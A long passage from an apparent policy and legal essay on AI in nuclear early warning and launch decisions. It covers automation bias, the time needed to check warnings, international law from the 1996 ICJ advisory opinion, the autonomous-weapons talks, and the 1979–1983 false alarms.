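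Governments promise to keep people involved in nuclear decisions, but they emphasise different jobs for them. Russia and China emphasise taking responsibility, which a leader can do after approving whatever the software proposed. The broader Western wording does more to help people catch failures, because it requires them to be involved at the stages where errors enter. None of the promises specifies how much time people will have, though they need time to do any of these jobs well.

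### Whether faster warning buys time

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will provide that time, since every minute that software saves in sorting data could be another minute for a president to think. The General Assembly feared the opposite, that AI would shorten the time for a response. Amoroso and colleagues explain how a faster machine could leave people with less time:

1. A false warning could lead to a nuclear war, so people should not act on a machine's warning until they have checked it.
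2. Checking takes time.
3. This extra time may cancel out the time that the machine saved, or exceed it.

They give three reasons why checking would still be necessary even if a system did well in tests. First, an officer cannot know from a high average accuracy whether today's alarm is one of the rare mistakes. Second, machine-learning systems make errors that people would not. Researchers have found many by constructing inputs that the software gets wrong but a person would not, and a warning system might have similar weaknesses that nobody has discovered. Third, a neural network may report an attack without giving reasons that an officer can assess.

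In an example with invented figures, a president who wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land must decide by minute 20. A human warning team finishes its assessment at minute 8. New software finishes three minutes sooner, but officers then need five minutes to check its work.

| Arrangement | First assessment | Checked assessment | Time left for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Minute 8 | Minute 8 | 12 minutes |
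| Software, with no check | Minute 5 | Never | 15 minutes |
| Software, followed by a check | Minute 5 | Minute 10 | 10 minutes |
| Software and people working at the same time | Minute 5 | Minute 8 | 12 minutes, after 3 minutes' notice |

In this example, the software saves three minutes but checking its work takes five, so the president has two minutes less. Leaving out the check would give the president three extra minutes, but would also remove the person whose job was to catch failures. If the missile came from a nearby submarine, the deadline might be minute 10. The president would then have two minutes with the human team and none with software followed by a check.

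The last row shows how a defender of AI could answer. If the human team starts work at the same time as the software, its assessment arrives no later than it would without the software, and the state can use the software's provisional warning to wake the president and assemble advisers. Amoroso and colleagues say only that checking may take up the time the software saves, and whether it does depends on how a state organises the work. But running both at once means paying for a full human team as well as the software, and someone will probably propose cutting the team once the software has been right for ten years.

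Software also cannot speed up some kinds of evidence. If ground radars first detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, as Knight-Boyle reports, analyzing satellite data faster will not help them detect it sooner, because the missile must first rise above the horizon. The president would get the first warning earlier and then wait longer for independent confirmation. Officials can use that wait to prepare, but it is dangerous if they treat the first warning as settled.

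Amoroso and colleagues stress that leaders need "quality" time to consider what the attack really is and whether a nuclear response would be justified. Ten minutes with a warning that someone has checked may be more useful to them than fifteen minutes spent wondering whether to believe a machine.

### When people follow the machine

People may also check a machine's advice badly, or not at all, even when no missile is on its way. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by the magazines *+972* and *Local Call* about Israel's war in Gaza. Anonymous military sources told the magazines that officers approved bombing targets proposed by two programs, Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender. One source described a jump from 50 targets a year to 100 a day and felt that superiors judged the officers by how many they produced. Another said that people often spent about 20 seconds on a target marked by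 Lavender, only to make sure it was a man. The magazines reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says that its analysts examine targets independently.

If the sources are right, the officers in Gaza were short of time because of their superiors. The same could happen in nuclear command, especially if one government speeds up its decisions because it believes another has done so. The comparison is imperfect, since a president would face one enormous decision rather than a long series of targets. Warning officers are more like the officers in Gaza, because they regularly assess harmless launches and stray signals, and they could get into the habit of approving the software's assessment long before a serious alarm.

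Automation bias has several possible causes. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how people under pressure rely on quick, automatic judgements and build the best story they can from the information in front of them. An officer's screen would show the heat of a suspected missile, but it would not show that Russia had no reason to attack that morning. People also start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. If the screen showed a 95% chance of attack, the officer might lower his estimate to 80%, but probably not to 5%.

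Fear of blame also encourages officers to defer to the software, because an officer who wrongly overrides it will be blamed personally, while one who follows it can blame the software. In a warning centre, someone who dismisses a real attack may leave the country unable to respond, while someone who passes on a false alarm can hope that a superior will catch it. If everyone in the chain thinks this way, a false alarm can reach the president without anyone really examining it.

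Psychologists have tested automation bias most thoroughly in aviation. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots flew a simulator in which the automated systems sometimes missed a problem or gave false information. Pilots made mistakes they could have avoided by checking other instruments, and some later falsely remembered seeing confirming signs. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This result bears on the second job that Amoroso and colleagues describe, because it suggests that naming someone to take the blame may do little to make that person more careful.

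In an experiment on automation bias in national security, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a brief introduction to AI might make them worse at supervising it.

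Neither experiment involved people who handle nuclear warnings, and ordinary adults identifying aircraft do not believe that their mistakes will kill anyone. Higher stakes might make people more careful, and the national security experts whom Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg tested were warier of acting on an AI's analysis than on a human's. So we should not assume that a president would obey a machine. But the evidence does show that putting a person beside a machine does not guarantee that the person will check it.

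People may also follow advice selectively. Amoroso and colleagues mention research suggesting that some users accept a machine's recommendations when these match what they already believe. A leader who expected an attack might then accept a false alarm and dismiss a correct all-clear. Better software may therefore not calm frightened leaders, and leaders may not correct the software's mistakes.

### How defenders would improve human control

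Those who want machines only to advise can accept that people are poor supervisors and still think human supervisors are worth having. Suppose, for illustration, that software produced one convincing false alarm every ten years. If officers caught nine in ten, one would get through every 100 years. If automation bias meant that they caught only half, one would get through every 20 years, which is still better than one every ten years with no officers. The difference between these catch rates is why a state should measure how often its officers catch errors, not just how many officers it has.

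Defenders can also point out that presidents have always depended on advice they could not check. A president cannot directly inspect a general's reasoning any more than a neural network's. But the president can ask a general who reports an attack what the radar showed, whether anyone disagreed and how sure he is, and can hear him hesitate. An AI system that could answer such questions reliably would reduce this difference, although a fluent answer might also make a mistaken warning more persuasive.

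Training is the obvious remedy. Amoroso and colleagues want it to teach "reflective skepticism", because officers who know only which buttons to press may believe exaggerated claims about AI. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that the training needs to be thorough. Instructors could plant errors in realistic exercises, using equipment disconnected from the live warning system, and record how often officers find them. Officers who have seen the software fail a dozen times will probably doubt it more readily, but they may behave differently when they believe the missiles are real.

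Designers can also change what officers see and when they see it. Amoroso and colleagues suggest interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, leave out distracting information and flag moments when people may be relying too heavily on the machine. For example, an interface could ask officers to record their own view of the radar data before it displayed the software's rating, so that they did not start from that rating. It could also require them to write down one innocent explanation for the signal. Both steps would take time, though perhaps only seconds, and a state determined to launch within minutes would be tempted to remove them.

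Independent sensors, such as the infrared satellites and radars that the American system already uses, give people something to check the machine against. AI could weaken this safeguard if one program combined the satellite and radar data and showed officers a single number. They would no longer see whether the two sources agreed, and an error in the program could affect both. So at least some officers should be able to see each source separately, before any software merges them. This would lose some of the convenience that makes AI attractive.

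Another remedy is for people to do the careful thinking earlier. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, has proposed "advance control directives" for weapons that operate too quickly or too slowly for people to supervise in the usual way. She modelled them on advance care directives, in which patients decide, while well enough to think clearly, which treatments doctors may give them later. A commander would set out in advance what a machine may do and in what circumstances, and would be responsible for the result.

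Such a directive could help to close a responsibility gap by recording who authorised what. It does less for the other two jobs, because a commander who signed it years ago cannot notice that today's alarm is false or decide that today's enemy deserves mercy. The medical analogy also fails in an important respect, since patients make these decisions about their own bodies, while the people in a target city have not consented to the directive.

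These objections apply mainly to directives that authorise a machine to fire. A president could instead issue one that forbids launching on satellite data alone, for instance, or before an officer who has not seen the software's rating confirms the attack. Such a rule could still do harm in unforeseen circumstances, perhaps by delaying a response that would have saved lives. But an old decision would not by itself kill a city's inhabitants, because a person would still have to choose to fire. Lowther and McGiffin's plan instead used a president's earlier choices to authorise a machine to respond. A restrictive directive would not really bind a president who could cancel it in a moment of panic.

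These remedies also need to be compulsory. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty, but they think governments might have to settle for rules in military manuals and national doctrine. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards. After the votes on resolution 80/23, national rules look more likely than a treaty. They could still save lives, but people in other countries would have to trust that the rules were being followed.

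### What control would have to include

Amoroso and colleagues propose a standard for decision-support systems. People must be able to judge whether the machine's assessment of the situation is correct, think carefully about its recommendations, foresee the effects of acting on them, and reject bad advice. No president could meet this standard alone in a nuclear crisis, because presidents do not interpret radar data. The whole chain of people would have to meet it together, passing on any doubts along with the information.

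For nuclear weapons, that would require at least the following:

1. Officers who assess an alarm can see evidence that the software has not processed into a single rating, and have time to compare it with the software's conclusion.
2. They can report doubts without having to prove the machine wrong, and superiors do not punish them for a reasonable mistake.
3. A named person answers for the assessment, another for the options and the president for the decision.
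4. The president hears what remains uncertain and roughly how many people each option would kill, and can always choose to hold fire.
5. Nothing launches unless a person acts. If an officer falls silent, communications fail or a countdown runs out, the weapons stay where they are.
6. The president has enough time to question the advice, talk to the other government and change his or her mind.

The fifth condition rules out a system that would fire unless an officer cancelled the launch in time, even though that officer would be on the loop. Such a system would treat silence as consent, but an officer who freezes, faints or cannot understand the screen has not decided to kill anyone.

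The last condition is the hardest to meet, mainly because a president with less than ten minutes cannot do much questioning, however good the software and however well trained the officers. Better warning might add a few minutes. Dropping the plan to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, could add hours, because the deadline applies only to a president who wants to launch before then. A state with missile submarines at sea could wait and still retaliate, although it might lose some of its land-based missiles, and its leaders and communications would also have to survive. Anyone who wants a human being to decide, out of respect for the victims' dignity, therefore has at least as much reason to object to launching on warning as to AI.

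Meeting all six conditions would satisfy only some versions of the dignity claim. The president would be able to understand what it means to kill a city full of people and would have a real opportunity to refuse, which is what some critics ask for. But the president would not be considering each victim individually, as Heyns's argument seems to require. Abolitionists would say that a president who used the time to choose a city had violated its people's dignity, however careful the deliberation.

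## What international law requires of a nuclear decision

No treaty in force expressly requires a human to decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon. Resolution 80/23 calls for human control but is not binding. The prohibition treaty bans any use of nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state is bound by it. If a duty to keep a human in charge already exists, it must follow from more general rules. The UN Charter governs when a state may use force, international humanitarian law governs how it may fight, and human rights law protects the people who might be killed.

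### The 1996 advisory opinion

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Fourteen judges replied in the advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). An advisory opinion carries authority but does not bind states as a judgment would.

The judges agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them completely. They also agreed unanimously that any use must comply with the Charter's rules on self-defence and with humanitarian law. Britain, Russia and the United States had accepted in argument that humanitarian law applies. Most of this law is older than the bomb, but in the Court's view it covers all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of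 the future". A government therefore cannot argue that launch software is too new to be covered.

The judges disagreed about whether any nuclear strike could comply with humanitarian law. Britain had argued that a small warhead used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians. The Court replied that no state defending such limited uses had specified when they would be justified, or shown that they would not escalate. It called nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but could not conclude that every use would break it.

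The Court split seven to seven on its main conclusion, and its president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote in favour. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that it could not say whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters, judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no complete ban existed, so they presumably found the conclusion too permissive. They and the seven judges in favour make at least ten of the fourteen who thought that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal.

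The Court was not asked who or what may take the decision, and did not discuss it. But the case it left open depends on whether a state's survival is at stake, which no sensor measures. A program could count incoming warheads and compare the total with a threshold, but someone would have to choose that threshold, and losing three cities might end one state but not another.

### When a state may defend itself

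Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and lawyers usually add that it must be immediate.

A response is necessary if nothing milder would stop the attack. Software can check some of the relevant facts, such as whether more missiles are still taking off. It is much less clear how a programmer would specify when a telephone call might work instead, since that depends on what the other government wants and whether it is telling the truth. Necessity is also hard to show for retaliation after the last enemy warhead has landed, because force must then prevent a further attack and not just answer the one that is over.

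Even the immediacy test, which looks the easiest to automate because a computer can measure elapsed time, requires a government to find out whether it faces an emergency urgent enough to justify force. In 1841 the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, complaining about a British raid on the steamer *Caroline*, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The last phrase describes how urgent the emergency must be, so it does not support retaliating automatically without checking that one exists. A state with missile submarines at sea would also find it hard to claim that it had no time to deliberate.

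Proportionality here limits a state to the force needed to end the attack, not to the number of people the enemy killed. The International Court of Justice held that this does not rule out nuclear weapons in every case, but that states must consider their "profound risks" and the damage to the environment. A programmer could easily write a rule against firing more warheads than the enemy had fired. But whether ten warheads would end the war or bring a thousand in return depends on how frightened people in another capital react, which the programmer could only guess years in advance.

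A machine would be well suited to one of the duties in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires a state that defends itself to report this immediately to the Security Council.

The Charter also restricts threats. The Court reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too, and it applied the same reasoning to humanitarian law. A government that announced an automatic system aimed at the inhabitants of cities would therefore be making an unlawful threat, even if the system never fired. Some states told the Court that nuclear reprisals, which answer one breach of the law with another, could be lawful. The Court said only that proportionality would limit any right to such reprisals.

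### Choosing and checking the targets

A state entitled to defend itself must still fight lawfully. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians, as well as weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. The ban on attacking civilians is the easiest legal test to program, since planners could remove cities from the target list, and a machine might follow that list more reliably than a president who wanted revenge. The ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns the weapon itself, and better software would not shrink the fireball or stop the fallout. The Court found that the destructive power of nuclear weapons "cannot be contained in either space or time".

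Proportionality in attack, a separate test from proportionality in self-defence, forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. This is the "hard" problem that Noel Sharkey described. A computer can estimate the deaths, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against destroyed missiles. Planners could program a rule for this in advance, but they would not know the target's military value at the time of the attack. In a retaliatory strike, some of the silos on the list would already have launched their missiles, and destroying an empty silo may not justify killing anyone in a nearby town.

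The rule of precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Its fullest version is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified. Britain and France joined on the understanding that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. In response to such arguments, the Court said that older customary rules still apply to nuclear weapons.

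A machine could apply part of this rule as a checklist, by not proceeding until both infrared and radar showed missiles. What is feasible beyond that depends on the circumstances, such as whether an officer can reach a colleague at another radar station. The duty to take precautions may even favour using AI. If software could expose false alarms that people miss, a state that didn't use it would not be doing everything feasible to verify an attack. Since nobody can recall a missile, the duty to cancel means all the checking has to happen before launch.

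In the protocol, these duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Critics of autonomous weapons often point out, correctly, that this must mean people, but those people include planners. Every test except perhaps distinction requires human judgement at some stage, and humanitarian law does not clearly specify when. A lawyer defending automatic retaliation could therefore adopt Heller's view that officials exercised that judgement when they wrote the program. But necessity, proportionality and feasible precautions all depend on facts that nobody knows until the day of the attack.

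### An attack that is not happening

Suppose software reports two hundred incoming missiles when there are none, officers check the report as well as they can, and the president honestly believes it and launches nuclear weapons in response. On a literal reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter, the president had no right to do this, because no armed attack had occurred. The response also could not have been proportionate, because there was no attack to measure it against.

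The Court has not ruled on a case like this. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, however, it described necessity as an objective requirement and refused to leave it to the judgement of the state using force. The opposing argument is that a leader can act only on the available evidence, and that criminal law in many countries excuses a person who reasonably but mistakenly believes they are being attacked. Excusing the mistake seems fair to the leader, but less fair to the millions of innocent people killed, whose survivors would be owed nothing.

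A state can act unlawfully and owe reparation even if its leader does not deserve punishment. The state it struck would have suffered a real attack and could claim a right to defend itself. Two governments could then destroy each other while both acting in good faith, and only the one struck first would have a plausible legal case.

Human rights judges have dealt with honest mistakes on a smaller scale. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army whom they wrongly believed to be about to detonate a car bomb. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had good reason for their belief. But it found that Britain had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was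 wrong.

Applying this reasoning to nuclear warning would shift attention from the president's last ten minutes to the years in which the state built the system, tested it and decided how long anyone would have to question it. When a machine launches by itself, the good-faith defence depends on the beliefs of the people who trusted the machine, since it has no beliefs of its own, and those people had plenty of time to find out whether their trust was justified.

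### The right to life

In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be arbitrarily killed, protected by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, still applies in war, but that humanitarian law determines which killings in the fighting are arbitrary. The Court thus partly rejected some states' argument that the Covenant's right to life had nothing to do with nuclear weapons because the Covenant does not mention war or weapons. On the Court's view, a machine-led nuclear launch that met the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precaution would not violate the right to life merely because a machine led it.

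The Human Rights Committee, the body of eighteen experts that monitors the Covenant, has gone further. In paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, its 2018 guidance on the right to life, the Committee warned that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including who would be responsible for their use (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky). It said that states should not develop and operate such weapons, in war or peace, unless they have established that using them conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on states that want these weapons but does not ban them.

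In paragraph 66 the Committee stated that threatening or using weapons of mass destruction, nuclear weapons in particular, is incompatible with respect for the right to life and may be an international crime. States must refrain from developing, acquiring and using them, destroy their stockpiles, pursue disarmament in good faith, and take adequate measures against accidental use. The last duty is the most relevant to automation. It could count against a launch system that sometimes fires without cause, and in favour of warning software that catches false alarms.

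Neither paragraph binds states in the way the Covenant does. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations, but governments may disagree with them. Nuclear-armed governments do not behave as if paragraph 66 were law. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

Shany and Shereshevsky use paragraph 65 to argue that human rights law is a better foundation for a duty of human control than humanitarian law:

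1. Humanitarian law has no rule for or against human control of weapons.
2. Human rights law protects dignity, and the Committee reads the right to life as including a life with dignity. If dignity includes the freedom to hold fire, as they argue on moral grounds, weapons that remove this freedom may violate the right.
3. Where humanitarian law has no rule on a question and human rights law does, the two do not conflict, and human rights law can govern the question even in war. Some lawyers already take this approach to privacy and personal data.
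4. So human rights law can require human control over an attack that humanitarian law would allow.

Shany and Shereshevsky also considered reading a duty of human control into the Martens clause, a provision dating from 1899. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Shany and Shereshevsky fear that powerful states would ignore such a duty, as those states largely ignored an attempt by the Red Cross to derive a duty to capture enemies, where possible, instead of killing them. They also fear that military lawyers would use the same method to derive new permissions from the equally vague principle of military necessity.

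Shany and Shereshevsky's own argument faces obstacles, several of which they admit. The Committee raised questions about autonomous weapons without answering them, lawyers have almost never applied human rights law to targeting, and a large enough gain in safety might override the duty. They would prefer a new treaty. Another obstacle is the Court's 1996 ruling that only humanitarian law determines whether killing with a particular weapon in war is arbitrary. They can answer that their argument concerns dignity, not arbitrariness, but the idea that Article 6 protects a dignified life rests heavily on General Comment 36. Heyns and Shany were both on the Committee when it adopted that text, so it is not independent support for their arguments.

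The argument is somewhat stronger for nuclear weapons than for drones. A government builds its warning and launch systems in peacetime, when human rights law applies in full. A false alarm may well come in peacetime too, and there may be no war for humanitarian law to regulate until somebody fires.

In 2022 another UN body, the intergovernmental Human Rights Council, asked its advisory committee of experts to study the human rights implications of new military technology. According to the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its thirty-third session* (2025), a group of fourteen members, including experts from China and India, prepared the draft. In February 2025 the committee agreed without a vote to finish the study and send it to the Council's sixtieth session. The study covers military technology in general. The committee can advise governments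 but cannot create obligations for them.

### People in other countries

Under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state owes rights to people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Most victims of a nuclear strike would be neither on the attacker's territory nor in its custody. The United States has long read the phrase as excluding people abroad. The Human Rights Committee reads it more broadly. Its General Comment 36 covers people outside the territory a state controls if the state's military activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, which clearly includes the inhabitants of a target city.

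The European Court of Human Rights has taken a narrower view of jurisdiction, at least until recently. In 2001 it rejected a complaint about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were not within the bombing states' jurisdiction. In 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks on people in parts of Ukraine that Russia did not control, but it relied partly on Russia's plan to gain control there. A state that fires a missile at a city on another continent usually has no such plan. The case law therefore leaves open the possibility that such a state would owe the city's residents less than if it hoped to rule them, which would be a strange result.

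The attacker's own citizens don't face this difficulty, because their state undoubtedly owes them protection. A state that installs a carelessly designed launch system endangers them, because a mistaken launch would probably provoke retaliation. They could bring the complaint in peacetime, although courts are often reluctant to review defence policy and much of the evidence would be secret.

### Who would answer for the launch

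A state cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. Under the general law of state responsibility, whatever its armed forces do, including with machines, counts as the state's own act. Enforcing that responsibility is harder. When the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to pursue disarmament, the International Court of Justice dismissed all three cases in 2016 without deciding who was right. After a nuclear war, there might also be no working court to hear a claim, or the responsible state might be unable to pay reparations.

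For individuals, much depends on what they intended. Three cases show where a responsibility gap could open:

- Officials program a system to destroy a city if certain conditions are met, and it does. They meant to kill civilians, so there are people to prosecute.
- A president orders a strike on a missile base because software has reported an attack that isn't happening. An honest mistake about the facts may remove the intent that a war crime requires.
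- An automatic system strikes the same base because of the same false report. Its builders meant it to answer real attacks only. They may have been careless, but under the statute of the International Criminal Court carelessness is usually not enough. Commanders can be liable for crimes by their subordinates, but software is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

The gap is therefore widest for honest errors, and the second case shows that it exists even with a human in charge. A president who acted on a faulty radar warning in 1980 might also have escaped punishment. Delegation widens the gap by removing an officer whom a court martial could have questioned about his failure to check, and by spreading responsibility for the mistake among contractors, testers and officials who each contributed a little. Most of these people would be outside the jurisdiction of the International Criminal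 Court anyway. Of the nuclear-armed states, only Britain and France have joined it, and France declared that the court's rules on war crimes concern only conventional weapons.

To narrow the gap, some legal scholars would adapt commanders' liability to autonomous systems, and others have examined whether developers could be guilty of war crimes. Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapons cause even if nobody committed a crime. War torts would suit accidents better than a criminal trial would, but victims would receive compensation without learning who was to blame.

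### Why some states resist a new rule

The United States told other governments in 2020 that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones. This is correct and resembles the Court's reasoning about nuclear weapons, but the existing law may still not be enough. Shany and Shereshevsky, who want human control, concede that current law does not clearly ban weapons without it. Someone who thinks the law should guarantee human control therefore has a reason to ask for a new rule. The American promise to keep a human in the loop is a policy that a later president could change.

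Russia correctly objects that "meaningful human control" has no clear legal definition. Shany and Shereshevsky also call the term vague, and note that on a broad reading it could cover a person's involvement in designing the weapon. But many legal terms were vague at first, and some still are. Nobody has precisely defined "excessive" civilian harm or "feasible" precautions, yet armies, including Russia's, are still supposed to obey those rules. States could also negotiate a definition, but Russia has opposed that too. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, Russia and the United States both objected in earlier talks to treating human control as a critical issue.

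A third complaint is that human rights bodies are the wrong forum, because weapons are a matter for disarmament diplomats and human rights bodies lack the military expertise and the mandate. India makes a related argument, insisting that talks on autonomous weapons belong under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023, partly to avoid a parallel process. This objection to duplication does not by itself deny that human rights are at stake.

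The complaint has some merit, since the Human Rights Committee could not inspect a warning centre or judge how two radars should share data. But it can ask whether a state has taken adequate measures against accidental use, as it might ask about dams or prisons. The choice of forum also matters because a single government can block a decision under the convention that India prefers, which works by consensus, whereas the Human Rights Council can vote.

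### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, and since 2016 it has had a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations document (2025), the group's mandate is to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument. In September 2025 the experts debated what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, and 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The General Assembly, in resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A United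 Nations transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva that November. By its midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for one. Løvold (2026), who also supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text shrank on the last night. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

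The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work will continue until 2028, and whether the result is binding will depend on what the experts recommend, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of stronger terms. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The new task is slightly more ambitious than the old one because the experts must produce an instrument and not just its elements, but any of the 128 parties can still prevent it from becoming law.

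Even a binding protocol would probably not cover nuclear weapons, because the convention is about conventional ones. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, begins its description of an autonomous weapon by limiting it to the convention's scope. The limiting words are in square brackets, which means they are not yet agreed, but deleting them would not extend the convention to nuclear weapons.

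The description would also fit nuclear systems badly. It covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". A system like Perimeter would have sent launch orders to missiles whose targets people had chosen long before, so its owner could deny that it selected any target. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal comes closer to fitting the description, because the software would pick a response from the president's list. Early warning software would fall outside the description, although it could determine what a president believes.

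States could write a separate treaty to close these gaps, as they did to prohibit nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states would probably refuse to join again. The Geneva talks may still influence them indirectly. If governments ever agree on how much time and information a person needs to control an armed drone, they will find it harder to claim that nobody knows what human control of a nuclear missile would mean.

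## Whether machines or people make fewer fatal errors

The safety case for automation rests on the empirical claim that machines would make fewer fatal errors than people. Nobody can check this directly, because no country has ever had to recognise a real nuclear missile attack. People who argue about it rely instead on past false alarms, calculations about rare events, and experiments that put AI models in charge of imaginary countries.

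### The American alerts of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliating, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear risks.

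Software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow reached the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, describes the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the live computer by mistake, as a distortion. Automatically comparing the display with the raw satellite data would have helped, as would keeping tests off the live system, but better missile recognition would not have exposed the simulation. NORAD opened a separate test site the following September.

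Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recounted how one of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when his military assistant rang to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for a second call to confirm the attack. That call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. Brzezinski avoided the error because he waited and other systems contradicted the alarm, not because he had any special insight into the data.

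The next alarms came from a cheap computer chip. Early on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. The alert ended after about half an hour.

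*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks. Hart and Goldwater, two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, traced the fault to equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message reporting zero missiles to show that the line was working, and the chip had randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

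Better missile-recognition software would have made no difference here, since the analysis was right and the error came afterwards. Engineers added a mathematical check for corrupted messages and a screen that showed NORAD what it was sending. They also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack report with the numbers set to zero. The GAO (1985), Congress's auditing arm, blamed lax test procedures as well as the chip.

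The officers judged the data well, but they also followed a bad rule. The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault, the false missiles reappeared and the crews started their engines again. Afterwards the command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

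Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, because trained people had to approve every step and had correctly judged the data. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, likewise assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the Archive summarises, is less confident, because the same officers might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or the two governments had been in a serious crisis. Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether officers busy tracing stray data would have recognised a real attack that followed it.

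### Petrov and the other errors of 1983

The alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed is the strongest argument for better software, because this time the detector itself was wrong. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite reported one American missile launch and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. A computer program was supposed to filter out such reflections but failed, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

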